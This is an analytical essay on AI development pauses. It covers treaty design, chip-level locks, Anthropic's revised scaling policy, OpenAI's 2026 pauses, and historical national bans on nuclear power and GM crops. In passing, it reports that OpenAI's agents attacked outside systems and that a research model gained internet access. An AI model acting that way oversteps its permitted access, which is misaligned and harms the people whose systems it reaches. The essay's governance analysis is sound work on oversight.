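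The record is mixed. In 2022 Congress passed generous subsidies for clean energy, and much of the resulting investment went to Republican-held districts. In 2024 eighteen House Republicans asked their leaders to keep some of the subsidies, but in July 2025 a Republican Congress ended or cut short many of them. Three years may have been too short for the new factories to gain political influence, or party loyalty may have mattered more.

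An AI pause would benefit inspectors and safety evaluators, whose jobs would depend on it, but there would be few of them. It would also benefit the far larger group of workers whose jobs a more capable system would take, some of whom have unions. American screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract that limits the use of AI. However, workers seldom notice when a pause has saved their jobs, and those who use AI heavily at work may want the next model.

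It is less clear whether AI companies would gain or lose from a pause. A company that already sells a leading model could keep selling it without paying to train a successor, and newcomers could not overtake it, so the strongest companies might quietly support a pause. But their investors have paid for growth that a pause would prevent, and a company in second place has good reason to want the race to resume. Chip makers would lose sales unless the pause required a new kind of chip. On balance, the losers look richer and better organised than the winners, so a government that wanted this sort of protection would have to create most of it deliberately.

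Policymakers should hesitate before giving groups a stake in an AI pause, for a reason that matters less in climate policy. A solar manufacturer's interests align with climate goals for as long as the problem lasts. But a worker whose job depends on a pause will want it to continue even after researchers have solved the safety problem. Such groups would resist ending the pause in response to new evidence as firmly as they resisted the temptation to abandon it early.

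### A treaty between rivals

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level in the Sanders bill. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so the treaty would forbid training another model with that much computation. People could keep using existing models.

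Verification of the treaty would start with chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones. Intelligence agencies and police would look for them using supply-chain records, power consumption data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. The treaty would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to those facilities, at least until engineers developed chips that could report on their own use. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, since AI could otherwise keep improving below the limit. The research restrictions seem much harder to verify, because a researcher can keep a promising idea in their head.

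The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues say could take decades, but it could also end sooner. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the treaty. The draft lets a small number of parties change the treaty so that the rules can adapt. They could lower the thresholds as algorithms improve, but the two governments could also agree to raise them.

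A country can also withdraw on its own, which arms control treaties usually allow. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and a statement that extraordinary events have endangered the country's supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Scher and colleagues expect their coalition to bring in reluctant countries with benefits or economic sanctions, and if necessary to suppress AI development outside it. The coalition would presumably do the same to a small state that left. Nobody could do that to the United States or China, so the treaty would hold between those two only as long as each preferred it to a race.

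That preference may be fairly stable. Take the less cooperative state from the earlier example, which values building alone at 4, a joint halt at 3 and a race at 1, and treat these as values per year. If it leaves, suppose that the other side needs half a year to catch up, which is roughly the American lead that Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025. Over ten years, leaving is worth

4 × 0.5 + 1 × 9.5 = 11.5

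and staying is worth 3 × 10 = 30. Only a government that looked less than nine months ahead would gain by leaving. But if half a year's lead were enough to build a superintelligence and shut the rival out for good, the state that left would collect 4 in every year, or 40 in total. The treaty is therefore most secure while both sides are far from superintelligence, and it weakens as either gets close.

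Leaving a treaty can also be easier than repealing a law. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after six months' notice and without a vote in Congress. If Congress wrote an AI treaty's limits into a statute as well, they would stay in force after such a withdrawal unless Congress repealed the statute.

### Restraining oneself and reassuring a rival

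A pause can restrain the country that adopts it or reassure its rivals, and the two aims require different mechanisms. A country that wants to restrain itself needs a mechanism that holds, whether or not anyone abroad knows about it, while reassurance depends on whether rivals can see the mechanism and believe in it. For example, a classified order with strict internal controls might restrain a government well without reassuring its rivals.

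In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to. They worry that a frightened rival might attack first. They leave aside proposals to refrain from building superintelligence, so the restraint they study is narrower than a pause, but the obstacles they find apply to both.

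Patell and Guest describe tying hands as raising the penalty for breaking a promise, for example by making the promise in public. The promise is convincing only if the penalty exceeds what even an aggressive government would expect to gain by breaking it. Otherwise, such a government could act restrained, wait until it had the advantage, and then break its word. AI makes this difficult because it may enrich the country that has it, so a penalty that looks ruinous today might later look trivial. They also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit.

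The other obstacle is that intentions change. New people take office, and current officials may think differently once dominance is within reach. A rival may expect this of Americans, just as supporters of a pause expect it of a later majority. If so, it will discount even a sincere promise from the present government, because it doubts that the next one will feel bound.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases than about the worst one. If a rival is unsure whether decisive superiority is possible, or expects to catch up eventually, modest assurances could be enough to keep it from attacking. For harder cases they consider "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make the feared conduct difficult or impossible, whereas tying one's hands only adds a penalty for it. For a pause, the closest equivalent is a chip that will not run the forbidden computation.

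### Chips whose owner cannot revoke a rule

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This guarantee processor could count the operations used to make a model and block any step that would take the total over a limit. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys, and it could also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Anyone could inspect the design, so that rival states could trust it. Nobody has built such a device to the required standard of withstanding attack by a determined government. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to be less secure.

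Petrie and colleagues describe what they call a binding commitment, in which the owner of the chips accepts a rule for a fixed period, cannot remove it during that time, and can prove this to others. Two states could use such commitments to halt large training runs without setting up an authority over both. The arrangement is weakest when the commitments expire, because each side may fear that the other will start training that day. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose renewing the commitments early.

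1. In January 2028 both states lock their chips for two years, and each checks the other's proof.
2. Both have agreed to renew by July 2029, six months before the locks expire.
3. If they do, the new locks run from January 2030 to January 2032 and there is no gap.
4. If one of them fails to renew, the other finds out in July, while all the chips on both sides are still locked. It can decline to renew as well, and neither gets a head start.

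If one state renewed the commitment on all its chips first, it could be bound until 2032 while its rival's commitment expired in 2030. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the two states take turns, each committing a fraction of its chips at a time. If each renewed a tenth per turn and one then stopped, the other would have only a tenth of its chips committed for longer than its rival's.

A government that wanted to escape the pause would have to defeat the enclosures or make chips without them. A country with its own advanced chip factories could make such chips, but replacing a national stock takes years and would be hard to hide. Developers might also train several smaller models, each under the limit, and combine them into one system, although Petrie and colleagues expect that to perform worse than a single large model. The hardware therefore cannot bind a government forever, but it makes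 leaving the pause take years, even if a legislature could decide to leave in an afternoon.

### A rope that nobody can cut

The same delay is a danger when the restriction turns out to be wrong, and early renewal makes it longer. If researchers proved in August 2029 that a new training method was safe, just after both states had renewed, the chips would stay locked until January 2032, almost two and a half years later, even if everyone involved agreed that the lock no longer served a purpose.

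Another problem is that the rules themselves may contain mistakes. Petrie and colleagues consider giving chips a minimal set of rules to fall back on when their other permissions expire. Like a bill of rights, these rules would always allow some harmless computing. Because nobody could force owners to update them, there would be no reliable way to fix a loophole. In an earlier version of the proposal, the rules would have restricted what future rules could contain. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably infeasible for early devices, because the lowest layer of code could never change and would have to be right the first time. Even if it were feasible, they see little guarantee that the people who set the rules would choose to limit their own power in this way.

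Letting somebody change the rules brings its own risk. A chip might need a new licence every few months to keep working. Petrie and colleagues regard expiry as the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely, because an owner could block a signal to stop. Such a chip stops when its licence runs out, whereas a chip under a binding commitment becomes unrestricted when the commitment ends. Whoever issues the licences could therefore shut down another country's hospitals and banks along with its training runs, unless the chips still allowed some basic uses without a licence.

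A compromise is to have several states hold the power jointly, so that a lock opens early only if all of them agree. That would cover the case of the safe training method, if everyone accepted the proof. It would also stop any one state from leaving the pause before the others. But it would not protect against a temptation they all share. If the United States and China both wanted the benefits of a forbidden system badly enough, they could agree to open the lock.

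## AI companies that bound themselves, 2023 to 2026

No country has yet signed a treaty to halt AI or locked its chips, so the nearest test of self-binding is how AI companies have treated their own promises. Anthropic made the most ambitious one in September 2023, when it pledged to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew that pledge in February 2026. The case is simpler than a national pause in one way, because the promise restrained the same company that made it.

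### The 2023 pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy rested on if-then commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company would need stricter safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), including filters on dangerous questions and better protection against theft of the model. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, quote the company describing the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

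The pledge allowed exceptions from the start. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, set a much lower bar. It said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic also pressed the US government to regulate. The company could also rewrite the policy.

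Even so, the pledge changed what Anthropic did. Holden Karnofsky helped devise such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full time in 2025 and led the later revision. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) credits the old policy with much stronger defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Those defences needed help from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal made it harder for any of them to refuse. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Eleven other companies adopted broadly similar frameworks.

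Anthropic loosened some of the more demanding parts of its policy in the meantime. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that the October 2024 revision lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. In March 2025 the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it widened the group of insiders whose thefts ASL-3 security did not have to prevent. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, for example that a three-month cycle rushed the tests. Each reason is plausible, but people also tend to have plausible reasons when they gradually give up a resolution.

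### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and removed the pledge to pause. It separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. ASL-3 remains a unilateral commitment. Security strong enough to stop most state-backed hackers became an industry-wide recommendation that Anthropic does not promise to follow itself.

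Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not adopt similar ones. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The company did not lower any safeguard already in place.

In return, the policy added disclosure requirements. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which also covers the riskiest models it uses only internally. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models pose the danger anyway, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The trust's members hold no shares in the company, and the trust chooses some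 of its directors.

Anthropic's policy still contains two conditional promises to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong safety case, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case and Anthropic's own precautions fall short of theirs. The policy requires no delay when several rivals are close behind and some of them are careless, which is the situation the company seems to expect.

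Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1 (2 April) made explicit that the company may pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not commit it to anything. Version 3.2 (29 April) gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 (26 May) rewrote the threshold for novel biological weapons.

Version 3.4 (8 July) changed the threshold for automated research, which version 3.1 had already redefined. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if human researchers were running out of easy ideas and AI only kept progress from slowing, because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, which is a reasonable aim. However, the same threshold triggers both promises to delay, and Anthropic, the company that would have to stop, has now redefined it twice in under five months.

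### Learning or giving way

Semafor's report on the February change credited a board member with saying that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The remark probably comes from Karnofsky's post, although he wrote "binding ourselves to the mast" and was giving his own views as an employee. He complained that people had mistaken the policy for a binding commitment, rather than saying that the company had abandoned one, and he held Anthropic responsible for that impression.

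On the kinder reading, the company learned that its pledge was badly designed. In 2023 it expected tests to show fairly clearly when a model became dangerous, and it hoped to use the results to persuade governments and rivals to act. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0, reported that this had not happened. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such trials finish. A company that stopped while the risk was this unclear would have had little evidence to persuade others to stop, and Karnofsky expected that most people would have seen it as crying wolf.

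Some of the later safeguards also turned out to be more than any single company could achieve. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic thought it might have a couple of years to reach that standard, so promising to do it alone came close to promising to stop for years. Karnofsky adds that the pledge was distorting the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have done the company great damage, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result.

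The harsher reading is that the company gave in to the pressure its pledge was meant to resist. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* at LessWrong, one reader recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. Another wrote that people had chosen careers partly because of it. The first reader argued that a promise is not a commitment if its maker can rewrite it at any time, and that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when its rivals did, it could have written that down.

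Competition was a known concern before 2026. When the evaluation group METR introduced such policies in 2023, it asked what would happen if careful companies slowed down and careless ones rushed ahead. Karnofsky himself says that the poor prospects for regulation had been apparent for some time. The timing also looks awkward. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model had not reached a threshold for automating research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed that threshold and the duty to make a case that the company had dealt with the resulting risks. In fairness, Anthropic had published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway.

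Karnofsky's point about distorted judgement supports the harsher reading at least as well as his own, because a precommitment should anticipate that the people it binds will strongly want to find that the trigger has not occurred. Anthropic removed the consequence of crossing a threshold, when it could instead have let disinterested outsiders decide whether a model had crossed one, much as Dutch psychiatric directives rely on a judge.

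Karnofsky replies that a principled revision made early is more honest than one made at the last moment. He thinks that if Anthropic had waited until the pledge was about to stop it, other developers would have concluded that such promises last only while they are convenient. This is a good argument about timing, but it leaves open whether the promise was worth keeping. Some of the people who decided that question had not made the promise. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments.

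### What would settle it

By the earlier criterion for distinguishing temptation, learning and a race, the ambiguity of the tests counts as learning. It was new information, and the company might well have changed the thresholds in its 2023 policy if it had known about it. The danger of stopping alone was already known, and it counts as a race. Version 3.0 itself describes a collective action problem. Karnofsky is gloomier and thinks some companies not far behind would treat another's pause as an opportunity. They would resemble the less cooperative state in the earlier example, which prefers building alone to a joint halt.

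Neither group of reasons rules out temptation, and three kinds of evidence would help. One is the company's internal record. Karnofsky had argued for the change for about a year, so he began before Anthropic had activated even ASL-3. If minutes from 2024 show directors raising the same objections when no burdensome threshold was near, that would favour learning as the explanation. If the objections appeared only as the thresholds and a sale of shares came closer, that would favour temptation. The sums involved are large enough to influence people. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that a leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

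More evidence would come from a period in which Anthropic was clearly ahead. The policy would then require it to delay a highly capable model that it could not show to be safe, and it could not cite competition as a reason to release the model anyway. A delay would be strong evidence that competition had been the real obstacle. Redefining the threshold a third time would suggest that it had not been.

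The remaining evidence is how Anthropic treats laws that would also bind its rivals. If it gave up its pledge only because it would have had to stop alone, it should want such a law badly. In March 2026 Williams and Freund thought its lobbying was weaker than that reasoning implied. By November its chief executive was asking Congress for power to block dangerous training runs, which counts in the company's favour. But it is easy to support a law that nobody has drafted, and the support will mean more if it lasts once a bill contains specific numbers.

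For now, what Anthropic learned and its race with other developers explain most of what happened. But the company released itself from its pledge to pause before it ever had to stop, so nobody can say whether the pledge would have held. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and on balance they preferred an honest revision to a promise the company would not have kept.

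California has since introduced a small legal penalty for breaking such promises. Its law SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer that violates its own published safety framework. But the developer can still withdraw a promise by changing the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

### The autumn of 2026

AI companies made a series of new commitments in the months after OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems in the summer of 2026.

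OpenAI twice stopped some of its work on its own initiative, and both times it decided for itself when to resume. Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

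These pauses were closer to repairs than to precommitments, since OpenAI stopped because something had gone wrong and resumed after changing its procedures. They still bear on the claim that no company can stop alone without falling behind, because OpenAI halted its most important work for eleven days and remained a leading developer. But eleven days is far shorter than the years that Anthropic feared, and rivals would respond differently to an open-ended stop.

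Amodei's first essay on pacing, in September, made one commitment that did not depend on what others did. Anthropic would give outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Such evaluators cannot stop a training run, but they make it harder for a company to break a promise quietly. The 2023 pledge had no such observers.

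On 29 September the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Basu notes that on the same day the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the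 summer's attacks, which weakens the case for self-policing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is also a promise to pause, but it is much vaguer than the company's 2023 promise because it includes no test and leaves the judgement entirely to Anthropic.

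He instead proposed legislation with five elements. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk. The other two elements were controlling the pace of frontier development and, in particular, limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic began a 14-day version of this wait as an experiment and also delayed one large training run by six weeks.

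The table shows who could release each company from its commitments and what release would probably cost.

| Commitment | Who can release the company | Likely cost of release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause | Its board, after consulting the Trust | Lost trust among staff and supporters, but no fine |
| Anthropic's promise to delay when clearly ahead | Its board, or the company by judging that its lead has gone | Small, since outsiders can seldom check the lead |
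| OpenAI's two pauses | OpenAI | Little, unless another incident followed |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic | Publicity, because the evaluators would know at once |
| White House Accord | Each signer | Possible displeasure at the White House |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Almost nothing, since it is an experiment |

The Accord is weaker than this entry suggests. A president's displeasure could badly hurt a technology company, but Trump wants the companies to press ahead, so a signer that neglected its audits to move faster would be doing part of what he asked for.

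### Too slow, or too cosy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to Amodei the next day. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports the waiting period but expects it to achieve fairly little. The group assumed in its model that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every improvement, however small. On those assumptions, a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four.

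The six-week delay to a training run gains only two or three days, because the company's researchers keep improving their methods. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low. The comparison still suggests that a pause on the largest training runs does little if research continues.

The deeper disagreement is about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and Lifland reads him as expecting a domestic slowdown to be roughly enough. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. It would then negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined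 to race anyway, he would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing the race.

This plan starts with a unilateral pause, which Anthropic decided it could not promise. A government is better placed to try one, because it can stop all its own companies at once and bargain with a foreign state. It also has a stated reason to resume if the talks fail, although the officials who judge whether they have failed might be the ones most eager to resume.

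In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the strategy behind Amodei's essay. Amodei says Anthropic can raise the industry's standards most effectively by leading the field, but admits that leading also speeds the field up. Mowshowitz thinks those standards are far too low to justify the extra speed, particularly since Amodei also concedes that a company in second place can still raise them.

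Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few labs would write the rules. This is a commercial form of the binding-others objection, and its strength depends on the rule. Outside testing and embedded evaluators cost roughly the same whatever a company's size, so they are a heavier burden for a small developer than for Google. The waiting period would mainly delay the company with the most capable model, giving the others time to catch up.

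Gomez's objection is strongest against arrangements companies make among themselves. Only six companies signed the Accord, all of them American, and Amodei grants that some agreements to limit the pace of progress would be legally difficult without government support. The objection is weaker against the law Amodei proposes. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to stay liable for careless harm even when they have complied with the law. The large developers would no doubt lobby over the details, but once a waiting period was law, none of them could shorten it by revising its own policy.

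## What happened to national bans when majorities changed

Several countries have banned a technology and then had to decide years later, with different voters, whether to keep the ban. These cases are a better guide to a national pause than Anthropic's pledge, because the bans applied to everyone in the country and lifting them required a public decision.

### Austria and Sweden vote on nuclear power

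In 1978 Austria had a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf and asked voters whether to switch it on. According to the House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, the conservative People's Party had dropped its support the year before, while the governing Social Democrats still wanted the plant. On 5 November, 50.5% voted against it, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes. Some voted no for reasons other than the plant. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave conservatives who had nothing against reactors a reason to vote no, but he stayed in office after the defeat.

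Parliament banned nuclear power that December with an ordinary statute. In 1980, about 420,000 people signed a petition to open the Zwentendorf plant. The owners agreed to liquidate the company in March 1985, according to *After the referendum*, a history on the plant's website, and began selling the fuel rods. The plant had cost 14 billion schillings (about €1 billion) and never produced any electricity.

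A year later the Chernobyl reactor exploded. Stockinger (1998), an Austrian anti-nuclear campaigner, put opposition to nuclear power at a constant 85–90% from then on. The source may be biased, but Austria's main parties have acted as if the figure were roughly right.

Austria's ban on nuclear power became part of the constitution only in 1999. By then it had lasted 21 years as a statute, and hardly anyone wanted to lift it. The *Federal Constitutional Act for a Nonnuclear Austria* (1999) forbids building nuclear fission power plants or starting up existing ones. Changing the act requires two thirds of the votes in the lower house.

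Some Austrian politicians have recently questioned the consensus. In September 2026 Karl Nehammer, a former chancellor, called nuclear power "stable" and "clean", and Vienna's climate councillor attacked him for it in APA-OTS's *Czernohorszky ad Nehammer* (2026). On 1 December Norbert Hofer, a former infrastructure minister who now works for a company developing a thorium reactor, asked for the 1978 law to be loosened for designs like his employer's. His press release, APA-OTS's *Droughts and the AI Era* (2026), mentions dry summers and the electricity that AI data centres need. Within hours his own party, the FPÖ, replied in APA-OTS's *FPÖ* (2026) that this was Hofer's private opinion and that it would propose no such change anywhere in Austria. Hofer's press release also leaves out a legal problem. A thorium reactor of this kind still gets its energy from fission, so he would need two thirds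 of parliament to change the 1999 act as well.

Sweden held its referendum in March 1980, sixteen months after Austria's, and the result was much less clear. Bergenäs, in *Sweden Reverses Nuclear Phase-out Policy*, considers it a major flaw that no option on the ballot supported keeping nuclear power. Two nearly identical options, which together won 58% of the vote, allowed up to twelve reactors and then a gradual phase-out that took account of the electricity needed for jobs and welfare. The third option, which would have closed all six working reactors within ten years, won 38.7%.

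The vote to give up nuclear power was only advisory. In June 1980 parliament decided that all twelve reactors could run but must close by 2010, according to the state-owned utility Vattenfall. This allowed the number of reactors to double before the phase-out.

Closing the reactors proved much harder. After Chernobyl, the government planned to shut the first two in 1995 and 1996, but politicians dropped the plan in 1991 after industry and unions complained about the cost. One estimate that Bergenäs quotes put the cost at more than 200 billion kronor and the job losses at 50,000 to 100,000. Parliament passed a phase-out act in 1997, and the two reactors at Barsebäck closed in 1999 and 2005, while the other ten kept running.

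In February 2009 Sweden's centre-right government announced that it would abandon the nuclear phase-out. At the time 62% of Swedes supported the nuclear programme and 19% opposed it. Parliament approved the change in June 2010 by 174 votes to 172, according to DW's *Power on* (2010). The government's bill, Regeringen's *Kärnkraften* (2010), repealed the 1997 act and the ban on permits for new reactors. It still required each new reactor to replace an old one at an existing site. Parliament scrapped those limits in November 2023, according to ANS's *Obstacles to new nuclear in Sweden cleared*.

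Sweden may have learned something, or it may have given in to a temptation that the voters of 1980 had foreseen. Those voters knew that closing reactors would mean losing electricity and jobs, since the winning options mentioned both. They could hardly have weighed climate change, which had become a main argument for nuclear power by 2009 and might have changed many of their minds too. But the Centre Party, which had led the campaign against reactors since the 1970s, also softened its position in 2005 to join an alliance with three pro-nuclear parties, and the alliance won the next election. Politicians can learn something and benefit politically from it at the same time, and the historical record rarely lets us separate the two.

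Repeal did not revive the industry for more than a decade. Four reactors closed between 2016 and 2020, twice as many as had closed under the phase-out. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Sweden* (2026), an industry profile, attributes this partly to the old policy, but also describes low electricity prices, expensive safety work and a special tax on nuclear capacity. New reactors depended on public money. Parliament approved state aid in 2025, and by the end of August 2026 the government had received six applications. Under an agreement from June 2026, the state will hold 60% of a company that plans three small reactors on the west coast. The Centre Party has now completely reversed its position. On 29 November it agreed to enter a coalition that will continue the expansion, according to Cunnane's *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus* (2026).

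Sweden is now considering how to discourage later majorities from abandoning nuclear power. In 2025 the government asked an investigator to work out how the state should compensate owners if future politicians close their reactors. A spokesperson for the Sweden Democrats said the aim was to make such closures "more difficult", according to World Nuclear News' *Sweden looks to protect nuclear investors from political U-turns*. The final report, which the government received on 3 December 2026, proposes state compensation, according to Regeringskansliet's *Utredning föreslår statlig ersättning om kärnkraftsreaktorer avvecklas på grund av politiska beslut* (2026). Penalties for changing course can therefore protect a technology as well as a pause. AI developers could ask for the same guarantee before they build large data centres, and granting it would make any future pause more expensive.

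### Germany leaves nuclear power twice

German governments changed their nuclear power policy three times in about a decade. In 2000 a centre-left government agreed with the power companies to end nuclear power, and the IAEA's *Germany 2011* (2011) records that parliament put the deal into law in 2002. Each reactor could generate a fixed amount of electricity and then had to close. Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the reactors' lives in December 2010.

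The extension lasted about eight months. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and three days later the German government announced the first of several measures that became known as the nuclear moratorium. According to BASE, Germany's nuclear waste regulator, an ethics commission then concluded that the country could leave nuclear power within a decade. Parliament voted for a second exit on 30 June, with support from both government and opposition parties, and the law of 6 August cancelled the extension.

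This case complicates the argument that precommitment should protect calm decisions from sudden emotion. The 2000 agreement came from long negotiations and the 2011 decision came a few months after a frightening accident, yet both led to the same policy. Merkel said that Fukushima had changed her view of the risk because Japan was a technically advanced country. That was a fairly good reason, although a tsunami on the Pacific coast was weak evidence about reactors in Bavaria.

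Germany then came under pressure to keep its last three reactors running, because Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and cut gas deliveries to Germany just as they were due to close. Parliament postponed the closure from 31 December 2022 to 15 April 2023, when the reactors shut for good, according to BASE's *Operating times*. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that week, 59% of Germans called the exit a mistake and 34% supported it.

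An ordinary statute, with no special threshold for repeal, had therefore outlasted majority support. The governing parties disagreed, the Greens had opposed nuclear power since their founding, and the reactors would close unless the government acted. The condition of the plants is now a much bigger obstacle to a return than the law. Owners have let staff go and dismantled equipment, and in October 2025 demolition crews blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen. In January 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the exit a serious strategic mistake, but Germany would still have no working reactor if it repealed the law.

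The government agreed in 2021 to pay the power companies about €2.4 billion for the second exit, after the Constitutional Court had found that the sudden change of 2011 violated some of their property rights. Sweden's proposed compensation would make such payments predictable.

A government that regretted a pause on AI training could resume much sooner than Germany could rebuild its reactor fleet, because the chips could be stored and the researchers would keep their knowledge.

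### A Swiss moratorium on its fifth extension

On 27 November 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium in the federal constitution on growing genetically modified crops. Before it expired, the government proposed extending it by three years through an ordinary law to gain time for scientific work, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009). Parliament has since extended it to 2013, 2017, 2021, 2025 and most recently the end of 2030.

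A national research programme reported in 2012 that it had found no particular danger to health or the environment from growing genetically modified plants, and that it expected only modest economic benefits for Swiss farmers. Parliament extended the moratorium that December anyway. The findings would have been a reason to end it if voters in 2005 had been waiting only for evidence on safety, but many wanted to protect the reputation of Swiss farm products, and a study of plant safety could not have changed their minds about that.

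Parliament hardly resisted later extensions. In 2025 the lower house voted 153 to 42 for the latest one, again to gain time, according to bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*. Swissinfo reported that nobody in the upper house voted against it. Parliament had first considered a two-year extension, and the government asked for five.

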